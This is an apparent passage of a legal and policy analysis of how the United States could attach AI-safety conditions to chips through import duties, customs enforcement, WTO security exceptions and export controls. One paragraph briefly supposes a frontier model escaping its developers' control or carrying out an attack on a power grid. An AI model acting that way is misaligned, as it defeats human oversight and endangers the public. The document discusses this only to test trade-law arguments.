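A reporting duty is the mildest of the four for companies, but it has the weakest connection to imports. Suppose the rule covered training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, which means about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (15,800 ÷ 16). If it achieved 40% of that peak in practice:

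10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

About 29,000 H200s could finish the run in 100 days, but their customs records would look identical if they were used to answer customers' questions instead. Officials can learn about a training run only from the company that carries it out, months or years after the import.

A general reporting rule would therefore regulate conduct in American data centres. Applying it to every large training run would give it the same flaw as the petrol fee in *Duncan*. Limiting it to runs on imported chips would make the link to trade clearer, but the threat would still come from the training rather than the imports.

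The government could improve its chances in court by making the reports a condition of duty relief. A company that claimed the data-centre exemption would agree to report its large runs, much as drug companies agree to report on their new factories. This would be a variation on the first design, because a company could still choose to pay the duty and not report.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to renew periodically, is a more direct legal basis for requiring such reports. It lets the President collect information from companies for the national defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Biden administration used it to require reports on training, model weight security and safety tests. Commerce had begun collecting information by late January 2024, and no one had sued when the institute wrote its survey that year. The institute doubted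 the arguments that the reporting requirement was illegal, although it noted that earlier uses of the power were mostly one-off surveys of an industry. Officials who wanted training reports would have little reason to use a trade statute instead.

### What Customs can check after entry

Customs already has a way to enforce promises about how imports will be used. Some goods, such as farm machinery, qualify for a lower duty if they are put to a particular use. The importer declares that use at entry, pays the reduced rate, and then has three years to prove the goods were used that way. If it cannot, it owes the full duty. Commerce could adopt a similar system for chips by publishing a notice. In January, EY (2026) advised importers to start building certification and record-keeping processes and to keep exempt and non-exempt chips apart.

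A separate customs provision, 19 U.S.C. 1592, penalises false declarations. Suppose a company claims the data-centre exemption for 10,000 H200s worth $300 million, knowing that the chips will go somewhere that does not qualify. It has avoided $75 million in duty, which it would owe in addition to any fine. The maximum fine is twice the lost duty ($150 million) for negligence, four times the lost duty ($300 million) for gross negligence, and the full domestic value of the goods for fraud. The government normally has five years to act, counted from discovery in fraud cases.

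These penalties apply to false statements made at entry. If a company meets the security standard when its chips arrive but dismisses its guards a year later, its declaration was still true, so fining it would require a continuing obligation, such as a signed agreement or licence terms. Customs officers also have no training to judge how well a company protects model weights, so another office would have to inspect and report back.

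| Hypothetical design | What officials could see at entry | What they would have to find out later | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for secure data centres | The exemption claimed and the site named | Whether the site still meets the standard | Repayment of the duty, and fines for a false claim |
| Licence for chips that report location | The licence and the chip model | Whether anyone has disabled the feature | Seizure of unlicensed chips; loss of future licences |
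| Bar on developers that refuse testing | The importer's name | Who is renting the chips, and whether the tests were serious | Refusal of later imports |
| Training reports | The number and speed of the chips | Everything the report should contain | None under customs law, unless the importer agreed to report |

Every design except the location licence is difficult to enforce because the importer may not control how the chips are used. If Foxconn imports a server and sells it to a cloud company, which rents it to a developer, Foxconn has no control over what happens in the data centre. The drug programme avoids this problem because the manufacturer makes the promises, Commerce checks them, and the duty can be reimposed. A chip programme would need similar agreements with data-centre operators and the power to reimpose duty on past imports.

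### Chips made in America and chips already installed

Section 232 does not cover chips made entirely in the United States. Few accelerators are made that way yet, but the share should rise after 2028. TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

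The chip duty is mainly meant to move production to the United States, so the more it succeeds, the fewer chips an import condition could cover. The developers with the most money, which a safety rule most needs to cover, would also find it easiest to secure chips made in Arizona.

For a few years, the President could instead attach conditions to imported parts, such as high-bandwidth memory from Korean factories. The case for doing so would be weaker, because a memory chip cannot train a model by itself and some memory packaging is also due to move to the United States.

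The President could also try to apply the condition to American-made chips, but a court would probably reject that because it would raise the main problem in *Duncan*, where the fee burdened domestic and imported oil alike. A Section 232 condition that stays close to imports would leave out a growing share of chips. Only a law that applies to chips regardless of origin would avoid both problems.

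A new proclamation could not add security terms to chips that have already been imported, whose importers made no commitment about security. Customs normally has a year to settle the final duty on an import and can reopen that decision afterwards only in limited cases, such as fraud.

This gap would shrink over time because developers replace and add to their chips quickly. If installed computing power doubled every year, chips that arrived before the rule would make up half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The older chips would still matter for models that need less computing power, and the compute needed to build a model with a given dangerous ability keeps falling as training methods improve.

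A president might try to bring existing sites under safety conditions sooner by making new imports depend on how a company runs all its data centres. A developer that wanted next year's chips would have to secure the sites it built three years ago. Frontier developers cannot stop buying, so most would probably comply. But the condition would also apply to chips that were no longer imports, so a company that sued would have a good chance of winning.

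## What world trade law says about security measures on chips

A chip measure can violate a treaty even if American courts uphold it. The United States belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade agreements. When Congress approved those agreements in 1994, it barred private parties from suing over them, so importers cannot use them to challenge a proclamation in court. Other governments can file a complaint at the WTO or retaliate against American goods.

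### What the rules forbid and what Article XXI excuses

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods. Three of its articles matter most for chips:

- **Article I** requires equal treatment. If a member gives an advantage to goods coming from one country, or going to it, it must give the same advantage to like goods from or for every other member.
- **Article II** holds each member to the maximum duties it has promised. For chips, computers and computer parts the American maximum is zero, under a 1996 agreement on information technology.
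- **Article XI** forbids quotas, licences and other limits on imports or exports, apart from duties and taxes, with a few narrow exceptions.

The 25% duty on the H200 violates GATT Article II on its face. The rule that caps H200 sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States conflicts with Article XI, and easier licensing for other destinations raises a problem under Article I.

Article XXI, the security exception, can excuse all of this. Its paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of three headings:

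- it relates to fissionable materials, the ingredients of nuclear fuel and weapons;
- it relates to traffic in arms, or to traffic in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", directly or indirectly;
- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The words "which it considers" let a member judge for itself at least whether its action is necessary. They might also let it judge which security interests are essential, or even whether one of the three circumstances exists. On the last reading, a government could excuse any tariff by announcing an emergency.

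### The test from Russia's transit bans

For about seventy years no trade tribunal ruled on the point. Then Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail trade with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From 2014 Russia had stopped some Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory, and from 2016 it made the rest detour through Belarus under seal. A panel, the group of trade experts that hears a WTO dispute, decided the case in April 2019. By the account in its report, the WTO panel went through these steps:

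1. **Does one of the listed circumstances exist?** The panel decides this itself. An emergency is a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels are not enough on their own.
2. **Did the member act during it?** This is a matter of dates.
3. **Has the member explained which essential security interests are at stake?** It may choose them, but it must act in good faith and cannot simply relabel a trade interest. The further the emergency is from war, the more it has to explain.
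4. **Could the measure plausibly protect those interests?** It fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that the claim is implausible.
5. **Is the measure necessary?** The member alone decides.

Russia's lawyers described the emergency to the panel only through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, lost control of a border, and refugees. The panel found this barely sufficient. The UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict, several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia, and the restrictions concerned the same border. Ukraine argued that Russia was really punishing it for signing a trade deal with the European Union. The panel thought this was only part of the explanation, because the deal and the conflict had both arisen from the same change of government.

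Russia won outright, which the journal case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls unusual for a WTO dispute. But a Ukrainian government working group advised against an appeal because the reasoning would help in other disputes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Economy Ministry working group recommends refraining from appeal to WTO in transit*. WTO members adopted the report that month.

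### Whether a government can be its own judge

The United States had argued in the transit case for the reading that Russia needed. It accepted that the panel had been properly set up but called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that there was no legal standard for anyone else to judge a country's view of its own security. In its *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2022) in the later Hong Kong case, the Office of the United States Trade Representative said that the United States had held this position since it joined the GATT in 1947.

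The textual argument is that "which it considers" governs everything after it, including the list. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from the steel cases, adds that the phrase about war and emergency modifies "action" rather than "interests". On that view, the phrase limits only when a member may act, and the member judges whether a war or emergency exists.

The 2019 panel conceded that the grammar allows this reading but rejected it. It reasoned that if members alone decided whether an emergency existed, the list would limit nothing, and trade obligations would rest on the "mere expression of the unilateral will" of each member. It also reasoned that an outsider can check whether there is a war or traffic in weapons. The panel rejected the argument that security is too political for a tribunal, answering that the International Court of Justice regularly decides legal questions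 with political backgrounds.

The drafting history also counts against the American position. American negotiators proposed the clause, and in 1947 their delegate explained that "emergency" referred particularly to the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it was already controlling its trade because of the fighting in Europe. The negotiators made the security exceptions subject to the agreement's ordinary dispute procedures.

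In the transit case, the panel's report set out the views of nine other outside governments, which all accepted some review but disagreed about how much. The European Union wanted panels to examine fully whether an emergency existed. Singapore considered that question "inherently subjective" and wanted panels to ask only whether a government had acted capriciously. China, which had not yet filed a complaint about chips, urged "extreme caution".

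The panels have the better reading of the text. The American argument is stronger as a prediction of what governments will do, since rulings by panels in Geneva have not led governments to give up measures they regard as vital.

### What later panels decided

| Ruling | Measure | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Traffic in Transit (DS512, 2019) | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Russia won | No appeal; members adopted the report |
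| Saudi Arabia, Intellectual Property (DS567, 2020) | Cutting a Qatari broadcaster off from Saudi lawyers; not prosecuting a pirate channel | Saudi Arabia won on the lawyers and lost on the piracy | Saudi Arabia appealed; Qatar dropped the case in 2022 after the two countries made up |
| US, Steel and Aluminium (DS544, DS552, DS556, DS564, 2022) | Section 232 duties, quotas and country exemptions | The United States lost all four | It appealed and kept the duties |
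| US, Origin Marking (DS597, 2022) | Hong Kong goods had to carry the label "China" | The United States lost | It appealed and kept the rule |

The Saudi case arose under the intellectual property agreement, which has the same security clause. Saudi Arabia had broken off diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. It found it plausible that keeping Qataris from hiring Saudi law firms was part of that break. It rejected the same defense for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a channel that pirated sports broadcasts, because prosecution required no contact with Qatar and the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries. This is the only case so far in which a measure passed the emergency test but failed the plausibility test.

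In the steel cases, the United States defended its duties by pointing to a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium, citing a G7 communiqué and an OECD meeting statement that expressed concern about it. In its report on China's complaint (WTO, 2022), the panel found that this evidence did not establish an emergency in international relations, so the security exception did not apply. It also found that the duties broke Article II and that the exemptions for Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea broke Article I. Raja (2022), in *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*, reports that the three other complainants (Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye) also won their Article XI claims against the import quotas.

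Twelve days later, the Hong Kong panel set a higher bar. The United States had ordered in 2020 that goods from Hong Kong be labeled "China", after Beijing imposed its national security law on the territory. The WTO panel compared the French and Spanish texts of Article XXI, which refer to "grave" international tension, and concluded that an emergency means a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states. It compared the state of relations to a thermometer running from friendly relations to collapse, and most serious disputes fall well short of collapse.

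The panel accepted that many governments were alarmed about Hong Kong, and the European Union thought there were significant signs of an emergency. But the United States still had agreements with Hong Kong on tax, parcels and air services, trade continued largely as before, and Congress had expressly excluded import bans from its sanctions law.

Two states that trade heavily while preparing for a possible war, as the United States and China largely do, might not meet the Hong Kong panel's test. The 2019 definition, which includes "latent armed conflict" and "heightened tension", is easier to meet. It also carries more weight, because members adopted the transit report but not the Hong Kong one. The Hong Kong panel was more flexible in one respect, as it did not require an emergency to involve military interests.

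### The chip duty under the test

The January 2026 proclamation relies on American dependence on foreign chip factories. This argument resembles the one made for steel and would probably fail for the same reason. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), a trade-law blog post, asks whether the United States would have done better by naming a different emergency. For chips, it could name the military tension around Taiwan, which a panel that followed the 2019 definition might accept.

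The government would then have to show that the duty plausibly protects Americans from the danger. But the duty exempts American data centres, which would suffer if war cut off Taiwanese supply, and falls mostly on H200s bound for China. It is hard to explain how a 25% charge on those chips makes a Taiwan crisis less dangerous. The good-faith rule against relabelling a trade interest as a security interest also seems to apply to a revenue deal like this one.

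The broader duty that Lutnick promised in September would be more plausible as a security measure, because it might lead companies to move factories. It could be harder to defend under Article I if it set lower rates for favoured countries, as the drone and medicine duties do.

No government appears to have complained to the WTO about the chip duty by early December 2026. Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico lose little while most of their shipments enter duty-free.

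### Export limits and China's complaint

On 12 December 2022, China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) against US restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, which had been imposed two months earlier. China accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far, according to *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022). A spokesman for the US Trade Representative replied that the WTO is "not the appropriate forum" for security questions (TechNode, *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions*, 2022).

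The United States still agreed to consultations, the talks that must come before a panel. It let Taiwan join but refused Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The letter accepting Taiwan, published by USTR, put Taiwan's share of global chip revenue in 2021 at 26%. Nearly four years later, China does not appear to have obtained a panel.

China still brings WTO cases. In March 2024 it complained about American clean-energy tax credits, and 24 other members reserved the right to take part. Unlike the chip case, that one produced a ruling, which South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) discusses. In mid-2026 China was also seeking a panel against India (World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India*). Beijing may have let the chip case rest because a win would not change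 American policy. It may also want to keep the security exception broad, because it controls exports of rare earths and other critical materials itself.

If a panel did hear the case, the export limits would be easier to defend than the duty. The United States would not need to show an emergency, because it could argue that the limits relate to goods that indirectly supply "a military establishment", and the treaty does not specify whose. No panel has decided a case on that clause. The 2019 panel suggested that "relating to" requires a close and genuine link between the measure and its aim, which a court would expect to see in the evidence. A refusal to sell to a military laboratory plainly has that link. To defend a ban covering every Chinese company, including one that sells video recommendations, the United States would have to show that civilian chips routinely reach the army.

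The January 2026 licence rule helps the US security defence by barring military users, which targets the danger more precisely than the near-total ban it replaced. But the United States will have trouble insisting that H200s shipped directly from Taiwan threaten its essential security when it approves hundreds of thousands of the same chips for China and takes a share of the price.

### Remote access and the services agreement

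Renting out chips over the internet is trade in services, which is governed by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its security exception, Article XIV *bis*, repeats Article XXI almost word for word, but refers to services instead of goods supplied for "provisioning a military establishment". Members must inform the WTO's services council as fully as possible of measures they take under it. No panel has ruled on Article XIV *bis*, but the wording is so similar that a panel would probably apply the 2019 test.

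The United States might not need the security exception to defend limits on cloud services sold abroad. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) mainly protects foreign suppliers and their services, and it has no equivalent of the GATT's ban on export restrictions. If the government stops an American cloud company from serving a customer in Shanghai, the supplier that loses business is American. China would have a better claim if the rule restricted a Chinese cloud company operating in the United States, because American commitments on computer services are broad.

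A limit attached to a chip's export is a restriction on trade in goods, so GATT Articles I and XI apply. This would be the case if Washington licensed H200s for a data centre in Malaysia on condition that it keep Chinese users out. China's 2022 complaint covers restrictions on both goods and services, since USTR describes it as covering chips and "their related services and technologies".

### Whether AI risk could be an emergency

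A government might limit chip shipments because it feared that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. That concern would count as an essential security interest, which the 2019 panel defined to include protecting the population from outside threats. But the measure must also fit one of the listed circumstances. The Hong Kong panel stressed that the emergency must be *in international relations*, and a dangerous model in a California laboratory is not a breakdown in relations between states. Nor is a race to build better AI, which looks like the economic and political competition that the panels excluded.

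That could change if an AI incident damaged relations between states. The Hong Kong panel said it would look at how badly relations had deteriorated, not at the cause. If one government blamed another for an AI-run attack on its power grid and the two broke off ties, limits on chips adopted during the crisis would very likely meet the panel's test. A government that wanted to act before the disaster would have no emergency to cite, even though safety conditions are meant to prevent disasters.

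The exception for supplying a military establishment is the more promising basis for rules on frontier compute, since armed forces use frontier models and the same cluster can serve military and civilian customers. It would support a rule against letting a rival's army train on the chips, but would not easily support one requiring civilian developers to test their models for accident risks.

A government that regulates chips to prevent AI accidents would do better to avoid Article XXI. The GATT's general exceptions, in Article XX, cover measures necessary to protect human life or health, although panels review whether a measure is necessary and whether it is disguised protectionism. The WTO's agreement on technical standards also lists national security requirements among the legitimate reasons for regulating a product. A rule that every accelerator sold in the United States must report its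 location, wherever it was made, could be justified under that agreement without any emergency. The rule would have to treat foreign and American chips alike and restrict trade no more than necessary. A condition that applies only at the border, as a Section 232 measure does, would lose this justification because it treats foreign chips differently.

### Why appeals lead nowhere

A losing member may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven that needs three members to hear a case. The United States, under presidents of both parties, has blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers. The body lost its quorum in December 2019, and its last member left a year later. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and without adoption the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. A government that loses can therefore stop the process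 by appealing to a body with no members, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void".

The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. WTO members never adopted the steel report because of the appeal, according to Kobayashi's (2024) case note for Japan's trade ministry. Washington had already said it would keep the metal duties (FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*) and the Hong Kong labeling rule (Fortune (2022)). At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were waiting to be heard, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

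The European Union, China and some other members have joined an arrangement that substitutes for the Appellate Body. Arbitrators hear appeals between them, and the result binds both sides. The journal article *Appeals after the Appellate Body* found too few cases by the end of 2022 to draw firm conclusions. Under the arrangement, a European complaint about Chinese limits on chip materials could end in a binding award, but one about American chip duties could not, because the United States has not joined.

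Talks on reform continue slowly. In June 2026 negotiators were still confirming and narrowing options from earlier rounds, according to World Trade Scanner. Even a working appeals court might not have made much difference to chips. The United States lost a case over Japanese hot-rolled steel in 2001, and USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute* (2023) shows it still filing status reports on compliance more than twenty years later. It was also filing them in 2026.

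### Retaliation, safeguards and deals

Governments that object to a security tariff mostly retaliate without waiting for a ruling. A 2019 trade-law blog post, *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, predicted that a ruling on the Section 232 duties would matter little because the United States was unlikely to comply and other countries were already retaliating.

Many of the countries that retaliated against the US steel duties claimed a legal basis in the WTO's safeguards agreement. A safeguard is a temporary duty against a surge of imports, and the agreement lets affected exporters withdraw equivalent trade benefits in some cases without first winning a dispute. China called the steel duties safeguards in disguise and in April 2018 put its own duties on about $3 billion of American goods.

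The 2022 panels held that the safeguards agreement did not apply to the US steel and aluminium tariffs because the United States had acted under Article XXI, even though its Article XXI defence failed. In August 2023 another panel ruled China's retaliatory tariffs unlawful. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* counted this as the first American win after four losses. USTR (2023) welcomed the finding that the US duties were security measures, although it had argued for years that panels had no authority to review them. China, like the United States before it, appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

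A government therefore risks little by calling a trade measure a security measure. Even if the claim is false, other countries can't use the quick legal route to retaliation, which is reserved for safeguards, and the slow route can be blocked by an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. Countries have not felt bound by these limits. India again described the renewed US metal duties as safeguards in May 2025, and since 2021 European Union law has let Brussels retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling with such an appeal.

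Other complaints end in settlements, as India's and Canada's steel cases against the United States did. The panel reports, such as WTO's *United States* (2023) on India's case, are a few pages long and record the agreement. Such settlements often violate Article I because they give one country a tariff rate that others do not get. The excluded countries can win a ruling on the violation but may receive nothing as a result.

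Retaliation can do more damage when a dispute is about chips, because the supply chain runs through countries that can withhold inputs. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which go into chip-making equipment and many other products. Within weeks, without a WTO panel having met, China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended for the same period a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Dutch and Japanese firms that make lithography machines and chip materials give their governments similar leverage, as do South Korea's memory chip makers.

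## How export controls govern chips, cloud access and models

An export licence can bind a chip's buyer for as long as the chip runs, whereas an import condition stops applying soon after the chip clears customs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the United States, move between foreign countries, or go to a new user or use within a foreign country. Unlike Section 232, it requires no Commerce investigation, and unlike IEEPA, it requires no declared emergency. Since 2025 the government has applied it to chips, rented computing power and, in June 2026, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier.

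### Lists, destinations and uses

AI accelerators fall mainly under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. A data-centre chip is in the entry's upper tier if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has enough TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The second test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could use in large numbers.

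Whether an exporter needs a licence depends largely on where the chip is going and who will own it. A sale in Malaysia can need a licence if the buyer's parent company is Chinese. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises the 2023 chip rules, which apply the requirement to companies based in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operate. The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others.

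BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies that cannot receive some or all American goods without a licence, and it restricts certain uses, such as missiles. Either rule can require a licence for goods that are not on the control list. The use restrictions apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the restricted use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that the use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking.

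Unlike Section 232, ECRA also covers an "in-country transfer", a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a Malaysian data centre buys accelerators to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, it has changed their end use without moving them.

Two rules extend ECRA to foreign-made goods. The first requires a licence for a foreign-made product if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25%. The second, the foreign direct product rule, matters much more for chips. It covers foreign goods made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. All the leading chip plants depend on American tools, so the rule covers TSMC's accelerators. The US government used a version of this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

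BIS can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, as it does for the H200. Breaching the conditions violates the Act. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In October 2024 BIS created a standing approval for foreign data centres, so that operators could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) described the aim as "trusted ecosystems" for the responsible use of advanced chips. Operators had to give BIS details of their security and customers and accept inspections.

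### Letters, and the H20

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Its regulations let it tell an exporter that a transaction carries an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use, after which the exporter needs a licence. The notice can be oral if BIS sends a written one within two working days. BIS does not publish these "is-informed" letters, so outsiders usually learn of one when the recipient discloses it to shareholders.

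Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips, and BIS turned the restriction into a public rule six weeks later. The H20 letter of April 2025 never became a rule. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the thresholds on the control list, but had given it faster memory than the H100. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

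Nvidia announced the reversal in mid-July, and the licences followed in August. The chip had not changed, and BIS had not amended any regulation. The letter bound Nvidia and, through it, every Chinese customer, and Nvidia could not have escaped it by meeting any condition. The episode lasted about three months, much less than a lawsuit would have taken.

### Why courts rarely intervene

ECRA exempts nearly everything BIS does under it from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so BIS does not have to publish proposed rules or answer comments. The exemption also covers the provisions that let courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The Supreme Court interpreted those same provisions in *Loper Bright*, so the ruling gives exporters little help.

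A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution, or ask for ultra vires review, in which the court considers only whether officials exceeded their powers under the statute. The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). In July 2020 Commerce put Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour of Uyghurs, which the company denied. It sued, arguing that ECRA allowed listings for threats such as weapons and terrorism but not for human rights abuses.

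The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. The mill had to show that Commerce had violated a "clear and mandatory" statutory prohibition, and the judges found none. ECRA includes the protection of human rights among its foreign policy aims and gives Commerce a general power to take other necessary steps. The mill's reading of the listing provision was reasonable and might have had a chance under ordinary review.

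FedEx lost a similar case the same month. It objected that Commerce could penalise a carrier for delivering a forbidden package even if the carrier did not know what was inside. The D.C. Circuit held that Commerce's reading of the law did not clearly exceed its authority. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court endorsed this narrow approach to ultra vires claims, which allege that an agency exceeded its legal authority. It compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass" that rarely succeeds.

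ECRA is also harder to challenge than Section 232 because Commerce does not have to investigate or find a threat before it writes a licence rule. An exporter that wins its case has no tariff payments to recover, either. A company could ignore a BIS order and challenge its legality in a penalty case, but the possible penalties make that reckless.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the broadest export rule on AI on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them.

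The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies in 18 allied countries could get chips with few limits. China and the other embargoed countries could expect refusal. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. Small orders did not count toward the quota.

Buyers could avoid the quotas by meeting security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the purpose as giving the most advanced chips and models to buyers that accepted certain "safety and security mitigations". A cloud company from an allied country could apply for one approval that covered its data centres in many countries. It then had to give BIS 60 days' notice before building in a new country, and could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group,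 according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

Other conditions reached the models themselves. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive of AI laws, shows how:

- A company from an allied country could store controlled model weights outside the group only in a facility that met set security guidelines.
- A buyer using the exception for allied countries had to certify that it would not rent out the chips to train models above the threshold for companies from outside the group.
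- A model trained abroad in a data centre built on controlled chips was itself subject to American licensing, and so was any version that somebody later fine-tuned.

The last provision extended the foreign direct product rule from chips to what people make with them, so a chip licence could lead to control over the finished model. No reading of Section 232 would support such control.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and the baseline security duties were due to start in January 2026 (JD Supra, 2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its officers would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chip companies and allied governments had protested the rule, and they did not need to win in court. Because BIS abandoned the rule before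 the security duties began, it produced no evidence about whether operators could meet them.

BIS did not remove the Diffusion Rule from the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had rewritten older provisions, so in the meantime exporters could not tell which of them still applied. One was the 2023 licence requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed in guidance that its non-enforcement policy did not cover this requirement, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed the ambiguity, a year after it arose.

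### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H200 chip could usually rent remote access to one. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with an interim rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed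 BIS to issue it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule still does not treat remote access itself as an export. The bureau will review licence applications case by case.

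"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or a little over 330 Blackwells. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, chips at the limit would perform:

0.4 × (12,000,000 ÷ 16) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second

Those chips would take about ten and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and about a year for one of 10^25. The threshold is low enough to keep a Chinese developer from training a frontier model at any one site. The total includes all data centres networked to work as one, but it does not appear to include chips that the same customer rents from unrelated operators. Seven hundred H200s from each of ten such operators would be awkward to train on but would work well for answering users' questions.

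The rule's other main provisions are these:

- **Later changes.** A data centre that bought its chips for another purpose needs a licence once it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **Existing customers.** Operators already providing that much power must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
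- **Recommendation systems.** The licence requirement does not cover the commercial software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
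- **Foreign servers.** Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not remove them from the rule, however small their share of its value.

The new control largely does not cover American data centres. Delivering a chip from Texas to Virginia is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent computing power in those data centres. The stalled IEEPA proposal on cloud customers would have helped officials see such rentals.

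Most of the rule's burden falls on foreign operators, who have very little chance of defeating it in an American court. They cannot challenge it under the APA, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the American Constitution. Their best option is to send comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027, although the rule is already in force. Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for skipping prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

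Courts may still rule on whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "contestable" assertions about this. If the government penalised an American supplier for one of those projects, the supplier could reply that BIS had told the industry since 2009 that cloud access was not an export.

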